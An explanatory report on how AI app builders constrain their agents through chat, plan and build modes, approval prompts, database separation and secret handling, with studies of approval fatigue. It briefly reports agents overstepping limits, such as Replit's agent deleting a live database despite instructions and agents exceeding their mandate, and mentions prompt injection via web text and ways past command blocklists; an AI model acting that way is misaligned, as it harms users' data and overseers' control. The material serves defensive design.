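# Safety controls in AI app builders: approvals, chat and build modes, and secret detection

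## How an AI app builder works and where its agent can be stopped

An AI app builder is a hosted service that turns a plain-language description into a working web application. An agent (a language model that acts through tools, for example by editing files, running commands or changing a database) writes the code, runs it and puts the result online. Lovable, Replit, v0, Bolt and Base44 are examples. The programming site Real Python describes Lovable as a tool for both developers and non-developers, who can preview the app immediately and deploy it with one click. The agent that lays out a home page may also create the table of customer records and connect the owner's payment account, so the platforms control what the agent may do and what may go live.

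### From a typed request to a live app

Suppose the owner of a small clinic asks Lovable for a site where patients can book an appointment and pay a deposit. As of October 2026, the request goes to build mode by default, and the agent changes the project directly. The alternatives are chat mode and plan mode. According to Lovable, the agent explores the existing code, edits browser and server files, calls tools such as search and web fetching, and reads logs to track down errors. It can work on a single message for up to 10 hours, though most take far less time. While it works, the user sees a list of tasks and can open a timeline of every step.

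On Replit, the agent also runs terminal commands, sets up a PostgreSQL database, defines its tables and manages migrations (scripts that change an existing database's structure). It can connect outside services, such as the payment company Stripe, and deploy the finished app. So the agent may turn the clinic owner's one sentence into a booking page, a table of patients, a function that charges a card and the code that connects them.

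Publishing puts a copy of the app at a public address. On Lovable this takes two clicks, and visitors keep seeing that copy until the owner publishes again. Replit packages the app, sets up the resources it needs, checks the release and routes a domain to it. Unpublished code changes don't affect the public app, but changes to data can, depending on the platform. Lovable warns that the preview and the published app share the same backend and data, so changing the database while building affects both.

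### Browser code, server functions and the database

Lovable's *Security best practices* describes three parts of a typical generated app as the basis of the company's security model. Browser code is everything the clinic's site sends to a visitor's browser, including the calendar, the buttons and the booking form. Anyone can read or alter it there, or bypass it. Server functions run on the host's machines and do the work that visitors must not control, such as charging the deposit. The database holds the patient table, with each patient's name, phone number and reason for the visit.

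A secret is a credential that must stay private, and the payment account shows why its place is in the server functions. Stripe issues keys in pairs. In Stripe's *API keys*, the company describes a publishable key, which is safe in browser code because it can pass on a customer's card details but cannot create a charge or read account data. The secret key has unrestricted permissions across all of Stripe's interfaces. The booking page can therefore carry the publishable key, while a server function reads the secret key from protected storage and makes the charge. If the agent pastes the secret key into the booking page instead, every visitor receives it. Putting it in an ordinary database table is little better, since the key would then be only as safe as the access rules on that table. (Stripe itself now recommends a restricted key for new uses on the server, with only the permissions the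 app needs, so that a leak does less damage.)

The database has its own keys. Lovable's built-in backend is based on open-source software from Supabase, a database hosting company. Supabase's *API keys* compares the publishable key to one taped to a building's front door that opens only the lobby, and the secret key to the building's master key. Older material calls them the "anon" and "service_role" keys, names that Supabase is phasing out by the end of 2026.

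What keeps the holder of the publishable key in the lobby is row-level security (RLS), a set of database rules that decide which user may read or change each row. For the clinic, one such rule could read:

```
create policy "own record" on patients
  for select to authenticated
  using (user_id = auth.uid());
```

The last line lets a signed-in patient read a row only if the account number in that row matches the patient's own. If someone replaces the condition with `using (true)`, every signed-in patient can read every other patient's record, while the app looks and behaves exactly as before. The publishable key in the page is not meant to be private, so these rules are the table's only protection. With RLS off, a stranger who copies the key may be able to read the table without signing in.

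Supabase explains that its secret key bypasses every RLS policy by design, because trusted server code sometimes needs the whole table. A server function that uses this key must itself check who is calling it. Lovable points out that visitors can call such a function directly, without going through the app's pages. The clinic could therefore have a perfect rule on its patient table and still leak the table through a function that doesn't check the caller.

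### Instructions and enforced restrictions

The clinic owner could type "do not touch the database" into the chat. Lovable advises users to include guardrails for sensitive areas in their requests, and its project knowledge feature stores instructions that persist across conversations. These instructions are text that the model reads. They may make an unwanted action less likely, but if the model misreads or overlooks them, nothing in the software blocks the action.

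For example, a post on Replit's user forum, *The Replit Agent can't remember the database architecture and believes it is an Agent bug*, describes an agent that kept treating an app's two separate databases as one, even though the user had documented them in every way available over a period of months. This is one user's complaint, so it doesn't show how often this happens. In a more serious case in July 2025, Replit's agent wiped a company's live data despite clear instructions, according to Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion*.

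An enforced restriction holds regardless of what the model outputs. A program can change a database only with a credential that permits changes, so the platform can block the agent's changes by withholding that credential. Replit's *Development and production databases* describes this arrangement as of October 2026. Each app has a development database for building and a production database for real users' data. In the agent's sessions, the connection setting points to the development database. The agent can view production data only through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes. The agent therefore has no connection through which it can delete a live booking, whatever the user types and however the model interprets it.

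The limit applies even when the user doesn't want it. On the same forum, ericgurr complained in *Go back to unified Database* that the agent could modify only the development copy when asked to correct errors in live data. Replit leaves such corrections to the user, who can turn on editing in the database tool and make them by hand.

Even so, the restriction does not rule out all harm to production. The agent can still see real patients' data in a read-only copy of the patient table. Changes to the structure of the development database, such as a deleted column, carry over to production at the next publication if the user approves them. The app may also rely on a database other than the one Replit manages, using a credential the user has added, and Replit's statement about its own production database does not cover that one.

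In May 2026, Lovable was offering a beta feature with separate Test and Live environments to prevent accidental changes to production data. Lovable says it will retire this feature on October 23, 2026, after which every project on its built-in backend will use a single database. Drafts will let users preview different versions of an app, but they don't provide a second database. If a clinic owner then asks the agent to delete test bookings, it will be working on the table that also holds the real ones. Base44's *Testing your app with test data* describes an optional test database, using the example of a bookings app with fake services and appointments.

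### The four points at which a control can act

Before work starts, the user can settle what the agent will do by discussing the request or approving a written plan. A mistake is easiest to fix at this stage because nothing has been changed yet. But a plan can't predict everything that will happen during the build. Lovable gives no cost estimate beforehand because the amount of work becomes clear only during execution, and the same must be true of some of the risks.

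At each action, the platform can refuse a step or hold it at an approval gate until a person agrees. Replit refuses some steps by making access to production read-only, and its Package Firewall, according to Replit, blocks malicious software packages before they download. Stripe offers an approval gate for account owners who tag a restricted key as belonging to an autonomous agent. A designated reviewer must then approve sensitive actions such as refunds and payouts before they take effect. If the clinic later lets an agent handle cancellations, the refund waits for a human even if the agent treats approval as unnecessary. Lovable's stop button also acts at this stage, but someone has to be watching, and changes already made remain unless the user undoes them.

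When a user publishes an app, the platform can scan it and hold back the release if it fails. As of October 2026, Lovable does not by default block publishing over a finding, meaning a possible problem reported by a security scan. A user with unresolved critical findings sees a warning and can choose "Publish anyway". According to Lovable, workspace administrators can turn that warning into a block, and new Enterprise workspaces start with the block on. Publication is a sensible point to check for a payment key in an unpublished app's browser code, but a check then is too late to prevent the deletion of a patient record if the builder has already been working on the live database.

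Rollback returns a project to an earlier state after harm has been done. Code and data usually roll back separately, which surprises people. Reverting a project on Lovable or restoring an earlier version on Bolt restores the code but leaves the database as it is. Replit can return a production database to a chosen moment. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, the history covers 7 days on the Core plan and 28 on Pro and Teams, and restoring the database does not restore the code. Replit notes elsewhere that such a restore covers the whole database and can replace newer data. If the clinic loses its patient table on Wednesday and restores the database to Monday, it may lose Tuesday's bookings.

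Rollback cannot restore confidentiality. If a stranger has copied a table of patient records, rolling back does not delete the copy. A leaked payment key has to be revoked and replaced.

### Users who cannot read what they approve

Approval gates are useful to professional developers because they read the changed lines, test the change on a copy of the database and often ask a colleague to review it. Many users of app builders cannot read the code. In *How do you manage Dev vs Prod in Lovable?*, Orrù describes creating and deploying things quickly without ever having coded before, then asks how to undo a database change without harming production.

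How well an approval step protects users depends on how clearly it explains what they are approving. If the clinic owner asks the agent to rename the column `phone` to `mobile`, software that compares the old and new database structures finds one column missing and another added. The comparison doesn't show whether the column was renamed or deleted and replaced. Replit asks the user at publication, and warns that the data will be deleted unless the user confirms the rename. A developer who saw `drop column phone` in the proposed change would stop there, but an owner who has never seen a database command has to rely on the dialog's wording and may well click whichever button finishes the job.

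Some checks need no programming. freeCodeCamp's *How to use Lovable responsibly* advises against publishing an app whose owner cannot say what data it collects, where the data goes and who can view or change it. The guide also suggests asking Lovable to explain unclear code. That may help, but the explanation comes from the system that wrote the code, and a user who cannot read the code has no independent way to check the explanation. Lovable tells users that they remain responsible for their app's security, that its checks cannot guarantee that security, and that apps with sensitive data may need a professional review, a category that surely includes an app with a table of patients.

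### What each kind of evidence can show

Documentation describes how a company intended a control to work when the page was written. It is the best source for defaults and exceptions, but it doesn't include failure rates. Controlled tests can measure those by giving several app builders the same request and counting the faults in the results. However, the requests are artificial and usually few, and the products may have changed by the time anyone reads the results.

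Surveys of apps that real users have published can show how common an exposed table or key is among the apps examined. Because these surveys cover only what is visible from outside, one that finds the clinic's patient table open will rarely show whether a scan missed the fault or the owner saw the warning and published anyway.

Incident reports can show how a single failure happened, but not how many projects avoided it. The parties may also disagree about who was responsible. *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), published by INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reproduces an entry from the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities about sites generated by Lovable up to April 15, 2025. According to the entry, weak RLS policies let attackers read or write database tables without signing in. The entry rates the flaw critical, at 9.3 out of 10, and records Lovable's objection that each customer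 accepts responsibility for protecting their own application's data.

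## Chat, plan and build modes

The owner of an app can limit an agent before it starts work mainly by choosing a mode. In chat mode, the agent discusses the app but does not change it. In plan mode, it inspects the project and writes a plan, which the owner can approve before the build starts. In build mode, it changes the project directly. Of the five companies compared below, only Stacker explains how its software enforces the chosen mode. Descriptions are as of October 2026 unless otherwise dated.

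### What the agent may do in each mode

Lovable has all three modes, and the conversation carries over when the user switches. Lovable says that in Chat mode, the agent answers questions about the open app without changing its code. If a change is needed, the agent shows a "Start building" card and switches to Build mode only after the user selects it. In Plan mode, the agent reads files and logs, often asks clarifying questions, and then usually writes a plan. Lovable notes that some of these conversations end without a plan, for instance when the questions show that the change isn't worth making. In Build mode, formerly called Agent mode, the agent carries out the work.

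A Lovable plan typically covers the main decisions and assumptions, the data the feature needs and the order of the steps. The user can rewrite the plan directly, or select a passage and comment on it to have Lovable revise only that section. Each revision creates a new version, and the user can move between versions with the arrows above the plan. To approve an older version, the user must first save it as the latest one, which helps prevent building from the wrong text. Approving the plan switches the project to Build mode and starts the work immediately, while "Skip" sets the plan aside.

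Replit has a single Plan toggle, and the agent builds when it is off. Replit's *Plan vs. Build Mode* describes Plan as read-only. In this mode, the agent turns a request into an ordered task list with four buttons underneath. "Revise" continues the planning, and "Cancel" discards the plan. "Build here" approves the plan and runs it in the current session, while "Build in background" approves it and runs it as a separate task. By default, a background task holds its changes until the user reviews and applies them, but the "Automatically apply changes" setting skips this second approval. Before a project's first checkpoint (a saved state it can return to), the only approval button is "Start building".

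In Bolt's Plan Mode, an "Implement this plan" button may appear under an answer, and clicking it switches the project to Build Mode. In Plan Mode, the agent can read the app's database but can't add, edit or delete data or change the structure of tables. It also can't create a database, or deploy or delete server functions.

Low-code services, which let companies build business software with little programming, have adopted similar modes. Salesforce's *Plan Mode* covers Agentforce Vibes, its building agent. The agent's plans have fixed sections, including "Non-Goals", which lists what the plan will not touch. Choosing "Approve Plan" switches to Agent mode and starts the work. If a user submits a complex request with Plan Mode off, the agent may suggest planning first.

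Stacker, a service for building portals, has Plan, Design and Build modes. In Design mode the agent can restyle existing pages, the navigation and the theme, but it can't alter tables or records. This suits a clinic owner who only wants the buttons in a different blue better than a mode that also lets the agent change the patient table.

### From a question to a build

Suppose the clinic's booking app is live on Lovable and its owner wants to let patients cancel online. In Chat mode, she asks what happens to the deposit when a patient cancels now. The agent looks at the code and answers that the clinic has to refund it by hand. A "Start building" card appears below the answer. She doesn't click it, because she hasn't settled the refund rules, and switches to Plan mode.

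She asks for a plan for online cancellation. The agent first asks how late a patient can cancel and still get the deposit back, and she answers 24 hours. Its plan has four steps: add a cancel button to the patient's page, write a server function that refunds the deposit through Stripe, delete the booking from the database, and free the slot in the calendar.

The deletion worries her because her accountant needs a record of refunded bookings. She types over that step so the app keeps the booking and marks it as cancelled, then saves the plan. Next, she selects the refund step and comments that the function must check that the booking belongs to the signed-in patient. Lovable rewrites the step and keeps the earlier text as a version. An owner who had never heard of server functions would probably have missed the need for this check, and without it one patient might be able to cancel another's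 appointment.

When she approves the plan, the project switches to Build mode and the agent starts changing the code and the database. Lovable moves the plan into a dated file in the project's `.lovable/plan/` folder, so she can later compare what she approved with what the app does. While the agent works, she adds that patients should also get a text message when they cancel. Lovable explains that the agent picks up such follow-ups at its next natural stopping point and includes additions in the current work. The text message therefore goes into the app without having been in a plan.

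### Missing tools or an instruction not to use them

The clinic owner relies on Plan mode to keep her app unchanged until she approves. How safe that is depends on whether the platform enforces the restriction or only instructs the model to follow it. The model acts by requesting tools, and the platform's software carries out those requests. If Plan mode has no editing tools, no request can change a file, but if the tools are still available, the owner is relying on the model to follow an instruction not to use them.

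Stacker's *Plan, Design, Build mode* describes the first arrangement. The user's choice of mode is sent with every message and determines which tools the agent has for its reply. In Design mode, the agent has no tools for changing table structure, records or settings. In Plan mode, it seems to have a tool for leaving the mode when planning is over, but Stacker doesn't say whether the user has to confirm this. Since the mode is sent with each message, the agent presumably gets the full toolset only with the user's next message.

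| Platform and mode | What the agent must leave alone | How the platform imposes the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Lovable, Chat and Plan | Code | Not stated |
| Replit, Plan | Code and data | Not stated |
| Bolt, Plan | Code, data, table structure, server functions | Not stated |
| Salesforce, Plan | Everything in the plan, until approval | Not stated |
| Stacker, Plan | Portal, table structure, records, settings | Toolset chosen for each message |
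| Stacker, Design | Table structure, records, settings, creating or deleting arbitrary files | Tools left out of the mode |

A mode marked "Not stated" may still have no editing tools. Replit's term "read-only" and Bolt's list of things the agent can't do would both naturally describe such a mode, but a company could use the same words if it only instructed its model not to edit and the model nearly always complied. Salesforce writes that Plan Mode "tells Agentforce Vibes to map out" the work, which sounds more like an instruction, though one verb in a manual is weak evidence.

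An owner could test Plan mode by asking for a trivial edit. If the edit went through, she would know that the mode doesn't block it. She would learn much less from a refusal, because the model would refuse whether it was following an instruction not to edit or lacked the editing tool.

Lovable promises that Plan mode never modifies code, but this leaves two gaps. Plan mode writes at least one file to the project, the plan itself, and Lovable doesn't explain how it prevents changes to other files. The promise also doesn't cover data, which matters more to a clinic than code does. In its May 18 changelog, Lovable (2026) specified read-only database queries for people who use the agent through Telegram, but it doesn't mention such a limit in its description of Plan mode.

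### What separate modes can and cannot prevent

The main benefit of a separate mode is that the owner can ask about a change without triggering it. In Build mode, the agent may take "could patients cancel online?" as a request to add that feature. When a user pressed "Skip" on a card of questions from the agent, Lovable used to treat this as approval for additional work the agent had suggested. According to the changelog, Lovable ended this, probably in September 2026, and the agent now continues only with the work the user had already requested.

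Users can also leave Plan mode without meaning to. In Lovable, a message sent in Plan mode runs in Build mode if it contains the command `/goal`, and the mode picker stays on Build until the user changes it. The agent then works on the goal without pausing to ask questions.

The separation between modes may apply only partly, or not at all, to the first build, when the agent creates the original tables and their access rules. A user who starts on Bolt's homepage in Plan Mode still gets the app's base structure before the plan appears. Stacker hides its mode switch until the initial build is over. On Lovable, however, a new project can start in Plan mode.

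A mode does not correct a bad plan. If the clinic's plan creates a table of cancellations but omits the rule that limits each patient to their own rows, the agent may follow it exactly and let every patient see the others' cancellations. The clinic owner caught the deleted bookings because she understands bookkeeping. But she might approve a plan without noticing that it lacks an access rule, particularly because one approval covers the entire plan.

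The build can also depart from a good plan. Once the owner approves, the agent has its full set of tools again, and it will run into problems the plan didn't cover, such as a failed test or a column that already exists. Lovable tells users that it builds only what they approve. But in describing their modes, none of the five companies mentions software that compares the finished changes with the plan. On Stacker, the agent itself marks the plan's work as complete. Salesforce's "Non-Goals" give the owner something specific to check afterwards, but Salesforce describes nothing that would stop the agent from working on an item on the list. Salesforce also warns that a plan may need adjusting if someone changes the project by hand between approval and execution.

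Replit's background tasks handle this problem better than an approved plan alone because the owner can review the result before it enters the project. Lovable now has something similar for apps on its built-in backend. Drafts, which are separate copies of the project, used to share the app's real data. According to the newest changelog entry, each draft now gets its own backend filled with example data. The clinic owner could build the cancellation feature in a draft and cancel a few invented appointments. When she accepts the draft, Lovable applies the database change to the live app without copying the test data.

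### Defaults and prices

Lovable, Replit and Stacker start in Build mode, and Bolt's users have to switch Plan Mode on. If an owner has never noticed the mode picker, the tool will therefore treat every message as a request to build.

On Lovable, price also affects the choice of mode. A Plan mode message costs one credit whether it produces a plan, a question or an answer. For larger requests, Lovable may start subagents (helper agents that research the project) and charge extra for their work. A Chat message typically costs a fraction of a credit. On the Free, Pro and Business plans, a daily allowance covers Chat messages until it runs out, while Enterprise customers pay from the first message.

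Build prices depend on the work. Lovable's examples are half a credit for turning a button grey, 0.90 for removing a footer, 1.20 for adding a login and 2.00 for a landing page with generated images. A plan costs a full credit, so it is not worth buying one for the grey button. The login is more troubling, because a plan and one revision cost two credits before the build begins, more than the login itself. An owner watching her balance therefore has a reason to skip planning on a change that decides who can get into patients' accounts. She can keep the cost down by settling the questions in Chat and typing her corrections into the plan by hand, because Lovable charges for messages. For a large change the plan is cheap by comparison, and Lovable recommends planning first for large or unfamiliar work.

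Lovable also has a beta feature called a credit check-in, which pauses a Build message when its cost reaches 20 credits, unless the user has set a different threshold or turned the feature off. It guards against an unexpectedly large bill. It has little to do with risk, since the agent would have finished the login long before reaching the threshold.

Replit charges for all work in Plan mode, including answers to questions, and the price rises with the complexity of the request and the length of the conversation. Bolt says planning uses far fewer tokens (the units of text by which it measures usage) than building, so its users save tokens by asking questions before they request a change.

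### How the names changed

Lovable has used "chat mode" and "agent mode" for different things, which can mislead anyone following an older tutorial. Plushcap's *Lovable Chat Mode ON* (2025), a summary of a Lovable post from January 2025, describes Chat Mode as an assistant for debugging and product decisions. On April 24, 2025, Lovable 2.0 turned it into what TestingCatalog's *Lovable 2.0 introduces Chat Mode Agent alongside Multiplayer support* (2025) called a "Chat Mode Agent", which could search files, read logs and query databases over several steps without changing the source code. According to Lovable's launch text on Product Hunt, the mode could decide when to take these steps. These features made it close to today's Plan mode.

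Lovable's Agent Mode was a separate feature. Plushcap's undated *Introducing Agent Mode (Beta)* describes an opt-in mode that built autonomously and was priced by usage, while the existing Default and Chat modes had fixed prices. For a time, Lovable therefore used the word "agent" for both a mode that did not change code and one that did.

In *Better planning, better apps* (2025), published on December 5, Lovable announced that users could start new projects in Chat mode, though the default was still to build immediately. It renamed Chat mode to Plan mode on January 28 in *Build more. Manage less* (2026). By May 18, 2026, Lovable's menu offered Build and Plan, but that month it still told users that approving a plan would switch them to "Agent mode". Each Plan message cost one credit at that time, with no extra charge for research. Replit had also promised a planning-only mode in 2025, after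 its agent deleted a live database.

Probably in September 2026, Lovable introduced the current Chat mode, which is cheaper than Plan mode and doesn't produce a plan. In April, Lovable's help entry *Where is Chat mode?* had directed people looking for Chat mode to Plan mode. Lovable now also has "Chats", which are private conversations outside any project. In Chat mode, however, everyone with access to the project can read what its owner writes.

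Mode names aren't consistent between companies either. Salesforce still calls its building mode Agent mode. On the app builder Zite, "Build" is the more cautious of two building modes. Zite says its agent asks for approval before certain actions in Build, but not before every edit, and that users who want fewer interruptions can choose Auto.

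## What users are asked to approve, and whether they review it

An app builder can require the user's approval of a plan, a single action or finished changes before it goes ahead. The approval button looks much the same each time, but clicking it may authorize one database edit or several hours of work. Most of the evidence on how carefully people review comes from professional developers, many of whom approve at least some actions without looking closely.

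### Plans, actions and finished changes

Suppose the clinic's booking table has filled up with test appointments, and the owner wants the agent to delete them. In Lovable's Plan mode, she approves a written plan before the agent changes the table. The plan is in ordinary language, so she can catch a mistaken intention, such as deleting every booking more than a month old. But she probably can't check which rows will be deleted, because the agent might not write the delete command until after she approves the plan.

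Hercules, another app builder, has its agent pause before sensitive steps such as editing data in the database, according to its undated changelog entry *Approve Sensitive Agent Tool Calls*. A banner above the chat box then offers "Approve", "Always approve", "Reject" and "Reject with comment". Because the command already exists at this point, a platform can show exactly what it would do. However, the owner sees the step in isolation and may not know why the agent proposed it.

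On Hercules, the owner can add a comment to explain what she objects to. For example, she could reject the step and add "keep anything with a deposit". If she only clicks "Reject", the agent can't tell whether she objects to this deletion or to deleting bookings at all, and it may try again by another route. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a study based on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of another 115, recommends that permission systems separate these two kinds of refusal.

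In Replit's background tasks, users approve finished changes. If they have set changes to apply automatically, they have in effect approved work the agent hasn't done yet. Reviewing a finished result suits people who can't read code if they can try the changed app and check that it still works, for example by making a booking.

However, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Delegation to Action Approval* that a command can delete data and a file read can expose secrets without leaving any trace in the finished code. If the agent texts forty patients while testing a reminder feature, the user can't undo that by discarding the feature.

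By default, Lovable's Build mode doesn't ask users for any of these approvals if they haven't requested a plan. They see file comparisons and summaries of changes already made to the project.

### v0's permission settings

v0 users choose how often the agent asks before running a command. As of August 2026, v0's *Terminal commands* describes three permission modes and three lists of rules, one each for commands that are allowed, denied or need confirmation.

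| Mode | Allowed command | Command marked "ask" | Command on no list | Denied command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | Runs | User confirms | User confirms | Blocked |
| Auto (default) | Runs | User confirms | v0 decides whether to ask | Blocked |
| Full | Runs | Runs | Runs | Runs |

The built-in allow list consists mostly of read-only commands, such as those that list files or show recent changes. Risky commands without their own rule fall into the fourth column, where v0 decides in the default mode whether to tell the user before running them. v0 suggests Ask mode for sensitive projects and production data.

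When two rules match a command, the one with the longer pattern applies, which could surprise a careful user. For example, if the clinic owner denies every command beginning with `git` but her team allows `git push`, which sends code to an outside repository, the push goes ahead.

In May 2026, an earlier version of v0's *Terminal commands* described Auto mode as stricter. According to that version, v0 paused for every command outside the allow list and showed a card with the exact command. It also described v0 as blocking `rm -rf`, which deletes a folder and everything in it, in all three modes. By August, v0 warned that Full mode skips this block and that equivalent forms of the command may get past it in the other two modes. v0 doesn't explain whether it changed the product or corrected the description. Because the chosen mode carries over to new chats, someone who picked Auto in May could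 easily still be relying on the old description.

The labels are misleading for the clinic's database, which matters more to its owner than files do. v0 connects to databases such as Supabase, and services such as Stripe, through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to outside tools. According to v0's *MCP Integrations*, also as of August 2026, a new integration starts on "Ask for Approval", and the alternative is "Always Run". Both settings only make the tools available, and neither overrides the chat's permission mode. The owner may therefore see "Ask for Approval" beside her database but never be asked to approve anything.

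In Auto mode, most database calls that match no rule run immediately. v0 can request approval first if its risk check classifies the tool's name as potentially destructive, but an agent may send a deletion through a general query tool with a harmless name. By its own account, v0 doesn't guarantee an approval request before a destructive call. An owner who wants one has to choose Ask mode or write a rule, and should check that no allow rule already covers the tool.

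### How much one approval covers

Clicking "Approve" on Hercules appears to cover one step, while approving a plan on Lovable starts work that continues until the plan is complete. If the plan includes the line "remove test data", the user has also approved whatever deletion command the agent later writes for that line.

Even without a plan, Lovable's agent can run for up to 10 hours on one Build message. It can start new work until the final half hour, when it finishes what is in progress and summarizes what remains. A one-sentence message can therefore authorize changes to many parts of the app, most of which the user never considered individually.

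Lovable's credit check-in, set at 20 credits by default, interrupts such a run. The user can continue, change the level or have the agent wrap up, and can use the pause to review the list of steps and file changes. But the check-in is triggered by cost, so the short command that empties the booking table doesn't set one off, even though a harmless redesign of every page might set off several.

"Always approve" also applies to future actions the user hasn't seen. Hercules doesn't specify in its announcement whether the choice covers the same edit, every edit to that table or every use of the tool. If it covers every use of the tool, an owner who clicks it to approve a correction to a patient's phone number also approves later deletions made with that tool.

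*Permission modes*, from the data storage and analysis company Snowflake, explains that users of its agent can allow a tool once, for the current session, or always on that machine. Some tools ask every time regardless. Calls to stored procedures (small programs kept inside the database) can also prompt again after "Always allow", because the agent can't always determine what a procedure will do. This exception seems sensible, since a standing approval is reasonable only when later actions will resemble the one the user saw.

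In practice, people grant very broad permissions. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, used mainly by developers. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of its command-line version had written a rule letting some shell commands run without approval, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything. About 62% of users had either bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), such shortcuts reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent may do.

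Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since someone who has clicked "Approve" twenty times may just be tired. An agent can also read too much into the original request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an example from the company's incident log in which a user asked an agent to "cancel my job". The agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, although it might have been someone else's. The same mistake could cancel the wrong appointment at a clinic with two patients called Anna Berg.

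### What makes an approval informed

The owner now types "delete the test bookings", and the agent writes this command:

```
delete from bookings where email like '%test%';
```

The condition matches any email address that contains the letters "test". Five of the six matching bookings came from addresses such as `test1@example.com`, and the sixth belongs to Marco Testa, a real patient with an appointment on Thursday.

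If the approval card only requests permission to edit data, the owner has no basis for deciding. Showing the exact command would help a developer, who might notice how loose the condition is, but the owner needs to see the six bookings. She will spot Mr. Testa's name without knowing any database language. The platform can list the bookings by running the same condition as a search before it deletes anything. The list should also include linked records in other tables, because some databases remove these automatically, so deleting six bookings might also delete their payment records.

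She also needs to know how to undo the deletion without losing newer bookings. Restoring the whole database might erase them. If the platform copied the six rows to a separate table before deleting them, she could restore Mr. Testa's appointment and leave everything else alone.

Finally, the platform has to run what she approved. Suppose she deletes nothing yet, goes to lunch and comes back to the card. Another patient whose address contains "test" has booked in the meantime, and the original command would now remove seven rows. The approval should instead apply to specific bookings:

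```
delete from bookings where id in (211, 212, 215, 216, 220);
```

This version removes the five test bookings she approved and cannot affect any new booking. If the agent changes the command after she approves it, the platform should ask for her approval again.

A developer can see the exact command and still not know what it will run. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in the file. The developer has to open the file to know what she is approving, and the agent could edit the file between her approval and the run.

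*Reframing LLM Agent Security* found that most approval prompts in products show a raw command on a single line. Commands can do the most damage but come with the least explanation. File edits get richer displays, such as a comparison of old and new text, and plans come with their own summaries.

The agent's explanation doesn't fully solve this, because the agent may have misunderstood its own command. Anthropic hides the agent's messages from its automated reviewer so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision, but a person who reads the agent's summary can still be persuaded. Hostile text that the agent reads, such as on a web page, can also influence what it proposes. The list of affected bookings should therefore come from the database.

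### How often people look before approving

Claude Code provides the largest body of usage data. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that its users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from 93% in the company's earlier account. Most of the prompts probably concern safe commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful reviewer would approve those too, so the high rate alone doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Plans may be easier to judge, but users can also reject one to ask for a better draft, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

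Anthropic also ran an experiment to distinguish careful approval from habit. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. People blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

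The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no data of their own to lose, so a developer working on a live database might review prompts more carefully. The decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, but the people who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic also has a stake in the result, because it published the figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check.

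Independent surveys have found similar results, though they rely on self-reports. Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about seven types of agent action, and 64% said they often approved at least one type without close review. For individual types, the share ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for accessing the internet and outside services.

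Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. The share was 70% among people aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, and 43% among those who reported no such awareness. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. It doesn't show that awareness makes people careless, but warning users about past incidents seems a weak remedy.

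Developers who inspected line-by-line comparisons of the changes were less likely to approve destructive commands, or changes to databases and production settings, without careful review. Perhaps the comparisons give people something definite to check, or perhaps cautious people are more likely to read them.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Salerno and colleagues had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of actions by an agent that deliberately went beyond its instructions. Participants used approval of each action, automated review, or rules they wrote in advance. Their own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. The prompts described each action without recommending approval, so leading questions can't explain those approvals.

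*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions go through automatically. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information. Some reports fell into both groups. Because the reports cover only cases that went wrong, they can't show how often automatic approval leads to harm.

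### Evidence closer to app-builder users

The figures so far mostly concern people who program for a living. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025) also covers this group, and cites an earlier study in which 75% of participants said they read every line of AI-generated code. The experienced developers in its own study avoided "vibe coding" (building software through plain-language requests with little or no attention to the code), but many app-builder users have no other way to build software.

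*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026) surveyed 162 people who vibe code, 54 each from three groups: non-developers, novices and professionals. About 45% of the professionals said they always check generated code before using it. The only respondents who said they never check it were non-developers. Non-developers were also more likely to say they give up on fixing a problem because they can't understand the code.

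All three groups had similar opinions of the code's quality and agreed that it can look right but contain hidden faults. The non-developers weren't noticeably more trusting, but they had fewer ways to act on their doubts. Fawzy and colleagues also found that people who spent more time coding without AI checked more often. After they accounted for this and other measures of use, being a professional or a non-developer no longer predicted checking. This is little comfort to the clinic owner, who has no practice coding without AI.

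*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025), a review of 101 practitioner sources, likewise found widespread uncritical trust and skipped testing. Neither work establishes how app-builder users behave when asked to approve an action. Fawzy and colleagues surveyed people about checking code, and three-quarters of them used ChatGPT. Deciding whether an agent may delete six bookings is a different task. An owner who knows her patients could do it better than a hired tester, but could do much worse if the approval card shows only a command.

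### Fewer prompts or better ones

Asking for approval less often reduces delay as well as fatigue. A task that could run for 10 hours overnight is of little use if it stops after ten minutes to wait for a click. In Anthropic's auto mode, a separate model, instead of the user, judges each action that the standard rules don't settle. In the experiment with the 1,053 testers, it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic also reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, although teams that choose it may differ from those that don't.

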